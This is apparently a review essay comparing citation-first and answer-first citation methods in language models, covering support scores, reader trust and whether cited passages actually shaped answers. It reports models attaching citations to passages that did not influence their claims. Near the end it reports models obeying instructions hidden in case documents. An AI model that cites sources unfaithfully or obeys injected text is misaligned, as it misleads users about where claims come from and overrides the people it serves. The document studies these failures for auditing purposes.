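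The inline system showed the clearest loss. In summarization, it scored 4.8 BLEURT points below uncited writing, more than four times the error in that difference. Keeping track of sources while choosing words may make a model write worse. Citation markers left in the text during scoring could also have lowered the score.

Rankings this close can also change between runs. In the 2024 tests on the same data, inline citation scored higher than the chain-of-thought variant on ROUGE-L in summarization, 20.3 to 19.5, but here it scored lower, 19.4 to 21.1. In question answering, citation-first writing led uncited writing by 5.5 points in 2024 and by 1.0 here.

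### References that began as cited answers

The reference answers for questions may favour systems that stay close to their sources, because those answers were originally written with citations. Slobodkin and colleagues took them from *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), an audit of four early AI search engines. The audit found that supported statements often copied or closely paraphrased the cited page, and keeping only the verifiable responses probably raised the share of copied text further.

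This bias can't explain the citation-first lead in wording for summaries, because their references are ordinary news summaries. If the bias explained the lead overall, the lead should be larger for questions than for summaries. It is smaller on both ROUGE-L and METEOR, but the error margins for questions are too wide to rule the bias out there.

The MAUVE scores for questions fit the suspicion better, because both citing systems come closer to the cited references than the uncited one does. But 45 answers or 65 summaries are very few for MAUVE to compare, so citation-first's score of 96.7 is weak evidence that it produces more fluent text. Human ratings would be more convincing, but the raters in the 2024 study, who gave citation-first text 4.9 out of 5 for fluency, didn't rate any uncited text.

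### Tracing "they" to "consumers"

In one of Hirsch and colleagues' examples, an answer about genetically modified food includes the words "They deserve to know what they are eating". Replacing "they" with "consumers", so that the claim makes sense on its own, is called decontextualization. The source span then has to mention consumers too, because "they" alone could refer to anyone.

Let o be the whole output, o₁…oₙ the pieces of it that the reader wants to check, and s₁…sₘ the cited spans. The citation succeeds if

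s₁ + … + sₘ ⊨ I(o₁…oₙ | o)

where I(o₁…oₙ | o) is the meaning of those pieces in the context of the whole output, and ⊨ means that the left side establishes the right.

The next table gives AutoAIS support for facts as worded in the output and for the same facts spelled out. For the system without citations, all the source documents count as the citation.

| Task | System | As worded | Spelled out | Cited content words | Uncited facts |
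|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | No citations | 82.2 | 84.5 | 1,682 | 0.0% |
| | Inline | 67.4 | 74.8 | 979 | 5.2% |
| | Citation-first | 80.3 | 58.0 | 33 | 0.4% |
| Questions | No citations | 69.5 | 71.0 | 4,637 | 0.0% |
| | Inline | 50.8 | 55.6 | 2,346 | 13.8% |
| | Citation-first | 88.0 | 83.9 | 43 | 0.0% |

Spelling out the facts lowers support only for citation-first. In the ferry example, the second sentence, "It sailed again in May 2021", rests on the span "sailed again in May 2021". The model could write "it" because the first sentence was already in its context, but the span doesn't identify what sailed. It therefore doesn't fully support the spelled-out claim, "The Ansley ferry sailed again in May 2021". The other two systems cite whole documents, which usually contain the missing name. Their scores rise slightly, perhaps because complete statements are easier for the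 classifier to judge.

This is a trade-off between fluency and support. Short references to people and things already mentioned made citation-first text more cohesive in the 2024 test, but they are also the most likely to depend on a name that is missing from the spans the sentence cites. Summaries lose 22 points and answers lose 4, possibly because a news summary follows the same people through several sentences. A system could repair many of these citations with little extra work by also citing the span that introduced the name.

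### People and the classifier disagree

Hirsch and colleagues also checked some of the spelled-out facts themselves, annotating 20 examples per task for every system except the inline one. "Located" in the table means that GPT-4o searched the available text for a short citation for a particular fact.

| Task | Text and citation | AutoAIS | Human judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | Uncited, all documents | 84.5 | 91.5 ± 2.3 |
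| | Uncited, located | 49.7 | 39.0 ± 4.2 |
| | Citation-first, own spans | 58.0 | 54.3 ± 4.4 |
| | Citation-first, located | 42.4 | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
| Questions | Uncited, all documents | 71.0 | 90.9 ± 5.1 |
| | Uncited, located | 65.4 | 59.5 ± 7.7 |
| | Citation-first, own spans | 83.9 | 53.6 ± 8.6 |
| | Citation-first, located | 69.6 | 50.2 ± 9.2 |

Hirsch and colleagues describe the two sets of results as showing similar trends. That is fair for summarization, but in question answering the classifier found support for 83.9% of citation-first facts, while people found it for only 53.6%. The gap is about three times its standard error, so the small sample of 20 examples doesn't easily explain it, unless those examples were unusually hard. The ranking also reverses, with citation-first 13 points above the full documents according to the classifier and 37 points below according to people.

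Two errors in opposite directions could explain this reversal. The classifier probably misses evidence in very long inputs, since it rejected many facts that people could find in the documents. It may also too readily accept short spans that repeat the claim's wording but leave out its subject. Either way, 83.9 isn't a reliable measure of the share of facts a reader could confirm from the citation.

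The table also compares the two orders, since uncited text with located citations is answer-first generation. Its citations are about as long as citation-first's, at 32 content words against 33 in summarization and 38 against 43 in question answering. The classifier scores citation-first higher in both tasks. People prefer it by 15 points in summarization and find no clear difference in question answering. So citation-first's advantage in summarization isn't simply due to citing more text, though the two methods also differ in how they choose the text they cite.

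### Finding a source when the reader asks

Hirsch and colleagues designed the location step for readers who want to check one detail rather than a whole sentence. The reader highlights some words, and GPT-4o rewrites them as a complete statement. GPT-4o then copies the supporting spans from the sources, and a program looks for close matches if a copied span isn't exact. After five failed retries, the system uses the citation that came with the text or, if there was none, all the documents.

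An alternative that seems to need less computation compares the internal states of a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, for the words in the claim and the words in the documents. It did badly, supporting 10% to 38% of spelled-out facts.

Checking one fact at a time does save reading. In summaries with human-annotated sources, the spans behind a single fact average 128 characters, and those behind a whole sentence average 231, a saving of 45%. (The paper gives 54%, apparently because it compares 128 with the length of the full source sentences behind a fact.)

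It also moves the cost of computation from writing to checking. Selecting spans first makes the prompts for writing about 90% longer than for uncited writing. But a later search through the selected spans needs a much shorter prompt than a search through the documents, 2,843 characters against 25,675 in summarization. Suppose that the uncited writing prompt has G characters and that readers look up q facts in each summary. The total prompt lengths are then:

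- uncited: G + 25,675q
- citation-first: 1.9G + 2,843q

The two are equal when q = 0.9G / 22,832. If G is about the same as the longer search prompt, which is plausible because both contain the source documents, q is about one lookup per summary. The result is nearly the same for question answering. So citation-first saves computation if readers check several facts, but uses more than it saves if they rarely check any.

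In summarization, however, evidence found within the selected spans supported fewer spelled-out facts than evidence found by searching all the documents, by both the automatic and the human measure. A search limited to those spans can't recover a name that the selection step left out.

### From quotation to free writing

The older evidence that grounding worsens style comes from an audit by Liu and colleagues. In early 2023, they collected answers to 1,450 queries from each of four search engines. People rated the answers' fluency and usefulness from 1 to 5 and judged whether the citations supported the sentences. The last column shows BLEU, which measures how closely supported statements matched the wording of their sources.

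| Search engine | Fluency | Usefulness | Citation precision | Citation recall | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.40 | 4.34 | 89.5 | 58.7 | 44.1 |
| NeevaAI | 4.43 | 4.48 | 72.0 | 67.6 | 30.0 |
| Perplexity | 4.51 | 4.56 | 72.7 | 68.7 | 22.3 |
| YouChat | 4.59 | 4.62 | 63.6 | 11.1 | 28.6 |

On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. This second measure, citation precision, had a correlation of −0.96 with usefulness, so the engines with the most accurate citations seemed least helpful. Liu and colleagues suggest that copying from sources explains this. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution that were accurate and supported by its sources but didn't answer the question.

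That correlation rests on only four points, and the usefulness ratings differ by less than 0.3. The correlation between copying and precision is weaker still, at 0.80. Chance could easily produce that with four systems, and it depends heavily on Bing Chat. The engines also used different models and searches. The audit is better evidence that fluent text can have poor citations than that good citations make text worse.

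In another early result, reported in the survey *Large Language Models for Information Retrieval* (2023), Aksitov and colleagues found that giving models more references improved attribution but reduced fluency.

Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, studied the cost of staying close to a source more directly. They defined five degrees of freedom, illustrated here with the ferry:

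| Degree | What the writer may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Return passages | Passages A and B in full |
| Quotation | Join exact quotes | "Divers have found cracks in the supports of the pier" (A). "The ferry sailed again in May 2021" (B). |
| Paraphrase | Reword, keeping all the information | Divers discovered that the pier's supports had cracked (A). The ferry resumed sailing in May 2021 (B). |
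| Entailment | Leave things out, combine them and draw conclusions | Cracks in the pier stopped the ferry for about two years (A, B). |
| Free writing | Add claims without a source | The ferry returned after two years of repairs (A, B). |

GPT-4 first wrote an answer made almost entirely of quotes. It then revised that answer into paraphrased, entailed and free versions without seeing the original passages again. All the versions therefore drew on the same evidence, which makes comparing them much cleaner than comparing search engines. Thirty-one annotators judged answers to 480 queries.

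With more freedom, responses became more fluent and useful, but a smaller share of their sentences was fully supported, and checking took longer. Paraphrasing alone increased the time needed to check a sentence by more than 40%. The paper reports that usefulness rose by up to 200% across the whole range. On the 1-to-3 rating scale, that would require a rise from the lowest rating to the highest, so the figure probably comes from a rescaled score.

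How much freedom the model needed to write more useful answers depended on the task. For medical questions and questions that combine facts from several sources, paraphrasing the quotes hardly helped, but letting the model also leave things out and draw conclusions did. When asked whether two films had directors from the same country, the model listed facts about both directors in its quoted and paraphrased answers, but began its entailed answer with "No". For questions that asked for an explanation suitable for a third-grader, simpler wording also helped. These results suggest that a model writing from sources gains little from paraphrasing each sentence in turn, and much more from being allowed to condense.

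The entailed answers were about as fluent and useful as those of Google's Gemini app at the time, and their citations supported far more sentences than Gemini's, which supported only 15.0%. The underlying models differ, but the result suggests that grounding need not make writing much less fluent if the model is allowed to condense its evidence. In all of Worledge and colleagues' GPT-4 revisions, 95% to 100% of citations supported at least part of their sentence. Worledge and colleagues credit this accuracy to choosing the quotes first. They also tested GPT-4 writing from memory with citations added afterwards. That system had lower citation precision, and its citations fully supported 43.4% of sentences. The change in order may not be the only cause, because the system also wrote without access to the sources.

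Two choices in the study make quotation look stiffer than it has to be. The researchers generated each quoted answer ten times and kept the one with the fewest words outside quotation marks, and they gave the freer versions a second draft.

### What the selection step leaves out

An answer can read well and still omit something important. In the DM-Lab system, for example, the selection step lost more than a quarter of the vital facts in the retrieved documents.

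Buchmann and colleagues measured how selection affects the answer itself, since their citation-first model saw only the passages that a search engine had picked. The scores below average the quality of the response over six tasks, ignoring its citations:

| Model | Citation-first | Inline | Answer-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 47.2 | 49.5 | 49.2 |
| GPT-4 | 49.0 | 55.0 | 54.8 |
| Flan-T5-XL, fine-tuned | 54.2 | 62.5 | 61.7 |
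| Longchat 7B | 29.7 | 31.5 | 32.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 38.5 | 39.8 | 39.2 |

Citation-first generation scored lowest for every model. For instance, GPT-4's accuracy on questions about medical trials fell from 87 with answer-first generation to 74 with citation-first. Its ROUGE-L on summaries of government reports fell from 27 to 20.

A control condition suggests that the missing text causes much of the loss in the summaries. When GPT-4 received only ten passages from the report, and wrote first and cited afterwards, ROUGE-L still fell from 27 to 22. But GPT-4 answered Wikipedia questions better from selected passages than from the full article, scoring 58 versus 52, possibly because selection removes distracting text along with evidence.

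Restricting what a citation-first writer can see seems to account for much of the gain in support in earlier experiments, but it also causes content to be lost. A system that selects more evidence at the start, or lets the writer request more, might keep most of the gain, though none of these experiments tested that.

### Correct answers with and without citations

Comparing the inline and answer-first columns of the same table tests whether citing distracts a model from answering. The model reads the whole document in both arrangements but is asked for citations only in the inline one. Inline citation scored slightly higher than answer-first writing for four of the five models. For the two GPT models and Flan-T5, it was never more than 0.5 points behind, even when the researchers shortened the documents. On average, asking for citations did little harm to correctness.

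Results on individual tasks changed more than the averages, in both directions. When it cited inline, GPT-3.5 scored six points higher on questions about scientific papers and four points lower on Wikipedia questions. All the results come from single runs, with at most 100 test items per task for GPT-4, so some of this variation is noise. C2-Cite's developers, however, did find that fine-tuning a model to cite reduced correctness.

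*Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* reports much larger effects, mostly in favour of citing. The next table compares answers without citations to answers from three forms of FullCite, the paper's inline citation method. It gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no", for yes-or-no questions and ROUGE-L for the others.

| Questions | No citations | Prompt only | Repaired | Restricted |
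|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 12.5 | 26.7 | 15.3 | 12.5 |
| BioASQ, yes or no | 38.6 | 81.8 | 69.5 | 63.9 |
| BioASQ, short facts | 36.7 | 42.2 | 52.6 | 52.3 |
| BioASQ, lists | 30.7 | 41.8 | 48.1 | 46.2 |
| BioASQ, summaries | 27.0 | 38.7 | 42.3 | 39.9 |
| ExpertQA, yes or no | 49.0 | 60.7 | 48.4 | 38.5 |
| ExpertQA, lists | 17.3 | 17.7 | 20.2 | 19.7 |
| ExpertQA, summaries | 17.5 | 17.6 | 17.3 | 16.6 |

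On the biomedical questions, the repaired variant beat uncited answers by an average of 19.9 points. The prompt-only variant scored high on yes-or-no questions, but the paper cautions that these scores don't show that grounded answers are more accurate, because models often answered without citing anything.

But leaving out citations can't explain those scores either. The answers in the first column, which had no citations, scored 38.6, compared with 81.8 for the prompt-only variant. A system that always said "yes" would score at most 50, so the uncited condition seems to have had some other problem, such as answers in the wrong format or missing documents. If so, the gains on the other biomedical questions may also reflect that problem more than any benefit from citing.

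On ASQA, scores drop from 26.7 to 15.3 and then 12.5 as the formatting rules tighten. The two stricter variants often produced no answer to these questions because of the citation format. A less strict format might avoid this.

### Readers like citations, supported or not

Readers may accept some loss of style because they value citations, but they also seem to value citations that don't support the text. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,652 votes from people who compared answers by two anonymous AI search systems to their own questions. It modeled the odds of winning using each system's general strength and features of the two answers. Each one-unit increase in the normalized difference in the number of citations multiplied the odds by about 1.23 (e^0.209).

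For roughly 800 conversations, a language model also checked whether each cited page supported its claim. Voters favored answers with irrelevant citations (coefficient 0.27) almost as much as those with supporting citations (0.29). Contradicting citations had no significant association with votes. These are correlations, and voters may have preferred answers with many citations for other reasons. Miroyan and colleagues found that voters also liked longer answers.

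In an experiment that supports the same conclusion, *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and some random. Participants trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less, but participants chose whether to check, so distrust may have led to the checking rather than the reverse.

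Experts appear harder to impress. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 comparisons of cited answers to scientific questions, judged by 102 researchers who had access to the sources. They separated the number of citations from their diversity, which they measured as

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of citations that go to source i. Four citations to four different sources give H = 2, while three to one source and one to another give H = 0.81.

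A one-standard-deviation increase in diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5. In a second set of 169 comparisons, the same increases raised it by 11.7 points and lowered it by 6.5, respectively. Judges in that set also penalized answers by 10.1 points when the citation markers didn't match the reference list.

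The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. Miroyan and colleagues describe their feature as the number of cited sources, so their voters may have been partly rewarding variety. Hou and colleagues controlled for the length and content of the answers, and their judges knew the subject. Repeated markers may simply annoy expert readers, which would make them a minor stylistic flaw.

Four language models that judged the same answers also favored diversity but, unlike people, didn't clearly penalize mismatched markers. Anyone using such a judge to compare the prose of citation-first and answer-first systems should therefore remove the markers beforehand, as Worledge and colleagues did for their human raters.

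Fewer citation markers would help only if the remaining ones are where readers want them. Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, showed people pairs of Wikipedia sentences and asked which one should have a citation. People most often chose medical claims, and they picked a medical sentence over a vaguely worded one 75.9% of the time. The best of 11 language models matched people's choices 62.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Every model chose sentences with numbers or people's names less often than people did, so a system that chose which citations to cut would tend to cut some that readers want.

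## Does the cited passage shape the answer?

A model can cite a passage that supports a sentence it would have written anyway. Readers can compare the two to check whether the passage supports the sentence, but they can't tell from the text whether the passage influenced what the model wrote. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) call a citation faithful only if the model had the passage as input, the passage supports the claim, and the passage had a causal effect on the claim.

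The ferry example can illustrate all four combinations of support and influence:

| Sentence and citation | How the model came to write it | Support | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cracks in the pier's supports stopped the ferry in March 2019" (A) | It took the cracks and the date from A. | Yes | Yes |
| "The ferry returned in May 2021" (B) | It learned the date in training and would have given it without B. | Yes | No |
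| "The ferry returned in May 2021, after repairs" (B) | B's mention of an unsafe pier prompted a guess about repairs. | No | Yes |
| "Storm damage to the pier stopped the ferry in 2019" (A) | It wrote from memory, and a later search attached A. | No | No |

A support score such as AutoAIS should pass the first two sentences and fail the others, but it can't tell the first two apart.

### Planting words in the wrong passage

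Wallat and colleagues suspected that models sometimes answer from memory and then cite whichever passage contains matching words. They tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter Cohere model trained to answer from documents, on real search questions with five Wikipedia passages each. They took a phrase the model had given a citation for, added it to the end of a passage that didn't support the claim, and asked the question again. In one case, the model had answered that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. When the team added "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, the model cited that passage too.

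| Passage that received the phrase | Reruns in which the phrase reappeared in the answer | Reruns that cited the altered passage for it |
|---|---|---|
| From an unrelated question | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Relevant but not cited before | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Cited before for something else | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The model cited up to 57% of the altered passages. The abstract gives this as the share of citations that lack faithfulness, but the figure doesn't measure how many of the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful. In the *Rocky* case, the model kept its two original citations, and the test doesn't show whether those passages had shaped the answer.

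A follow-up also complicates the memory explanation. The team reran the 273 cases in the middle row with only the altered passage, and the model produced the original statement again in 57 of them, compared with 111 when it was given only the passages it had originally cited. A model answering from memory could have repeated the statement in either condition, although its training to rely on documents may have discouraged this. The experiment is good evidence that matching words attract citations, but weaker evidence that the answers came from memory.

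Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B and added a control without planted words. Planting didn't raise the citation rate for passages that the answer already cited elsewhere. The model cited 100% of these somewhere in its answer without planting and 79% to 90% with it. For relevant passages that the model hadn't cited for the claim, planting raised the rate from zero to 9–15% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions and to 3% on a set based on web pages.

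These rates are much lower than 57%, perhaps because the prompt allowed only one citation per sentence, so the model had to drop its original source to cite the altered passage. It sometimes did so even when the original was clearly better. For example, it first cited an article about Heath Ledger for the fact that he played the Joker. After the researchers added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary instead.

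Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may just have been following instructions, since the prompt told it to answer only from the passages and the altered passage contains some of the claim's words. They haven't checked by hand how often this explains the result.

The study also tested three search agents trained from the same model, with rewards mainly for correct final answers. All three received fixed passages instead of searching. Two showed no reliable difference from the original model, while the third, R-Search, followed the planted words more often on the web-based questions (5.9%, against 2.9% for the original model). Training for correct answers didn't make citations more faithful here, though the study could have missed changes smaller than about seven points.

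### From "chosen first" to "shaped the text"

Citation-first generation seems to avoid this problem, because the system has no citations left to choose once it has written the text. The argument that it guarantees faithfulness goes like this:

1. The system chooses the passages before any of the text exists.
2. The model writes each sentence conditioned on its chosen passages.
3. Therefore, the passages shaped the sentence.

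Buchmann and Gurevych describe such methods as "enforcing a strict mapping between evidence and response". The first premise is true by construction, although a model that already knows the answer may select passages because they agree with it. The second is also true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Conditioning on a passage only means that the passage is among the model's inputs. It influences the sentence only if the sentence's probability would be different without it. For a sentence s, a question x and chosen passages C, one measure of this is

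log p(s | x, C) − log p(s | x)

Suppose the model would write "The ferry returned in May 2021" with probability 0.95 if it sees Passage B and 0.90 if it doesn't, a difference in log-probability of about 0.05. Suppose also that it would write the sentence about cracks with probability 0.80 if it sees Passage A and 0.02 if it doesn't, a difference of about 3.7. A citation-first system could produce both sentences in the same way, but only the second would depend much on its source.

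A sentence can include content from outside the spans chosen for it. In the prompted version of *Attribute First, then Generate*, some unsupported details seem to come from the text around those spans. The model can also draw on memory. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026), a study of search agents, gave two models 3,869 test questions without any documents. DeepSeek answered 36.65% with an exact match, and Qwen3-32B answered 18.58%. These figures suggest how much memory could contribute, but they don't measure how much it does when documents are present.

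A model can also depart from the sources it selected, which is why FRONT needed extra training to keep its answers consistent with its quotes. Command R+ predicts which documents it will cite before it writes. In Wallat and colleagues' tests, its final response cited all of the predicted documents in 820 of 1,430 cases and only some of them in 522. (They write that it cited 46% of the predicted documents, which is hard to reconcile with their table.) It cited a document outside its selection in only 12 cases. The model therefore departed from its selection mostly by dropping sources, which could make the citations more faithful if it hadn't used those sources.

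In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) asked six open models whether the facts of a case violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, on private and family life. They then asked about Article 3, on torture, with the same facts. The models usually named the article at the start of their reasoning, before their internal states indicated a settled verdict. Yet changing the article changed the verdict in only 31% to 59% of cases, depending on the model. The remaining verdicts didn't necessarily ignore the law, since the same verdict is sometimes right for both articles. Rewording the question without changing the article also changed 14% to 23% of verdicts in the five models tested this way. Naming an authority first therefore doesn't guarantee that the verdict depends on it, though here the authority came from the question and not from a retrieved passage.

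ReClaim's interleaved version and GenerationPrograms show the writer only the selected spans, so it can't draw directly on the surrounding document. Other information can still influence what it writes. ReClaim's claim model also receives its earlier references and claims, so Passage A could influence a later sentence that cites only Passage B. In GenerationPrograms, the instructions can pass on information from outside the spans, because the model that writes them is given the full documents. Neither system can remove what the writer learned in training.

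Editing the spans would directly test whether they shape the answer. If a researcher changed "May 2021" in Passage B to "June 2021", a writer that relied on the passage would give the new date. If a restricted writer still wrote "May", the date probably came from memory. With edited spans, an ordinary support score would also measure influence, because the model is unlikely to produce an invented date without reading it. The support scores published for these restricted systems don't show whether the spans influenced the answer, because true facts may be in both the spans and the model's memory.

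### Removing passages after the answer is written

Wallat and colleagues call citations added after the answer is written unfaithful by design, because a separate search chooses them. That is true when the search looks for text similar to the answer, but a system can also measure which passages influenced the finished answer.

In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) test whether a passage shaped the answer by removing parts of the input. They divide the documents into sources, usually sentences, and repeatedly remove a random selection of about half. Each time, they calculate the probability that the model would write the same statement from the remaining sources, without having it generate a new answer.

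Let vᵢ be 1 if source i remains and 0 if it doesn't, and let f(v) be the probability of the statement given the remaining sources. ContextCite then fits a simple linear model, called a surrogate, to the results:

log[f(v) / (1 − f(v))] ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

The weight wᵢ is the influence score of source i. The left side is the log-odds of the statement, which suits a linear model better than a probability because it isn't limited to values between 0 and 1. The fitting method, lasso, sets most weights to zero, since a statement usually depends on only a few sources. In one example, 32 rounds of removal were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

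In the ferry example, suppose the statement "Divers found cracks in the supports of the pier" has a probability of 0.9 when the matching sentence from Passage A is present and 0.1 when it is absent. The log-odds are 2.2 and −2.2, so the Passage A sentence gets a weight of 4.4, the difference between them.

Random removal also works better than removing one source at a time when sources repeat information. Suppose a third passage also reports the cracks, and the probability falls to 0.1 only when both reports are missing. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so neither would seem to have any influence. But across all four combinations of keeping or removing the two reports, the average log-odds are 2.2 when a given report is present and 0 when it is absent. Each report therefore gets a score of 2.2 before lasso shrinks the weights.

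A model's training can supply the same information as a cited passage, and the researcher can't remove that source. If the model can also produce the ferry's return date from training, removing Passage B will have little effect, even if the model copied the date from B when it wrote the answer. A low score therefore doesn't rule out influence, though a high score is good evidence of it.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores by removing the top-ranked sources and measuring how much less likely the statement became. With 32 rounds, ContextCite matched or beat the other methods, including semantic similarity, on Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini. Many answer-first systems choose citations by similarity, so they probably miss some of the passages that influenced the text.

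Removing documents can also reveal influential passages that the answer doesn't cite. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, removed each of ten retrieved documents in turn and had a small model answer again. For a question about whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, seven uncited documents changed the output, while one cited document had little effect. The count of seven means less than it seems to, because the system labels a document influential if its effect reaches the higher of a fixed minimum and the median for that question, so about half of the documents should be flagged. The method needed about 11 runs per question, and the researchers left it out of their full test of 7,405 questions.

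### Cheaper traces from inside the model

Attention weights indicate how strongly a model draws on each earlier word as it writes the next one. Collecting them takes little computation, but averaging them over the whole model is unreliable. In the ContextCite tests, averaged attention performed nearly as well as ContextCite on Llama 3 8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, improved on averaging by learning how far to trust each attention head, one of the many components that produce these weights. Their method, AT2, scores a source as

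score(source) = Σ θₕ · aₕ(source)

where aₕ is the attention that head h gives the source and θₕ is a learned coefficient. The team trained the coefficients to predict the effects of removing text, using 32 removals for each of 2,000 examples. That takes about 64,000 passes through the language model, after which tracing a new answer takes less than half the time of one pass. AT2 performed about as well as methods that run many removals for every answer, so the training pays for itself after roughly 2,000 answers.

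*AttriBoT* (2024) saves computation in another way, by using a smaller model to discard unlikely sources first. Discarding more sources makes the method faster but less accurate.

Comparing the hidden states of a claim and a source also takes little compute, but it gave poor results in *LAQuer*, so Buchmann and Gurevych left it out of their tests. They used attention to choose citations instead. On two further datasets, these citations were on average at least 10% better, in relative terms, than the ones the models wrote themselves. The method was less reliable for complex reasoning and short, reworded answers. Their scores measure whether the citations included the necessary evidence, not whether that evidence influenced the answer.

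An answer-first system can therefore give faithful citations if the model read the documents before writing. This requires either dozens of extra model passes per answer or one compute-intensive round of training, as well as access to the model's probabilities or attention weights. The system also needs a separate support check, because a passage that the model misread can get a high influence score. Closed-book drafts have no passages to trace. Wallat and colleagues suggest naming "model memory" as the source for claims from memory.

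Tracing an answer to its sources can also be the first step of citation-first generation. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had Llama 3 8B answer questions from the full context, used ContextCite to find the sentences that most influenced each answer, and had the model answer again from only those sentences. The new answers were more accurate on both question sets, probably because the model had less irrelevant text in its context.

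### Influence through searches and notes

A page can shape a research agent's report without providing any of the wording. For example, a page that mentions the harbour authority might lead the agent to search for the authority's notices and find Passage A.

*Bridge Evidence* (2026) describes a way to measure this by deleting one of the ten documents returned by a search and replaying the agent's run from that point, keeping everything earlier the same. The method attributes any later difference to the missing document. For a run with five searches, testing every document would take 50 replays. Chance can also cause differences, as it did in Selvam and Ghosh's repeated runs. Unless the agent's output is deterministic, researchers also need replays with nothing deleted for comparison.

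Many agents also pass notes to each other, so the one that writes the report may never see the pages it cites. Hirsch and colleagues found mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of sampled output from agents that condensed one document at a time, and in 70.8% of sampled output from the agent that writes research notes in Nvidia's AI-Q. They tried telling the final writer to avoid uncited notes and giving it excerpts from the pages instead of notes. These changes raised citation recall by 5 points and precision by 3 to 7. Their audit checks whether each agent's inputs support its output, not whether the inputs influenced it, but excerpts at least let the writer use the cited text directly.

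### When support is enough

A reader who only wants to check when the ferry returned needs a reliable passage that gives the date, whether or not the model used it. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* that a supporting citation would still be valid if a different model had written the same text.

Buchmann and Gurevych therefore want models to cite supporting documents even for facts they can state from memory. Wallat and colleagues disagree, arguing that such claims shouldn't have citations because readers may think the claims came from the cited documents. Buchmann and Gurevych seem to be right for checking facts, since removing the citation to Passage B would only make a true sentence harder to verify. A system could avoid misleading readers by labelling the citation as support, not as the claim's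 origin.

Influence matters more to someone investigating the system. A developer who wants to know why an answer mentions repairs needs to find the passage that prompted the guess, which a support check would miss. The same applies when someone has tampered with a document. ContextCite ranked malicious instructions hidden in the context as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. In the legal experiment, five models followed an instruction hidden in the case facts in 73% to 96% of cases, though in some of these they would have reached the same verdict anyway. An auditor who checked only the law named in the explanation could miss the instruction.

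Whether a cited passage shaped the answer also matters for crediting publishers. Selvam and Ghosh found that pages were cited more often when they presented the same facts with headings and lists, so a publisher's citation count is a poor measure of how much its pages contributed to answers.

Tracing can also help check facts. Cohen-Wang and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B to judge whether its own answers were correct, giving it either the full context or only the sources ContextCite ranked highest. It distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better with only those sources.
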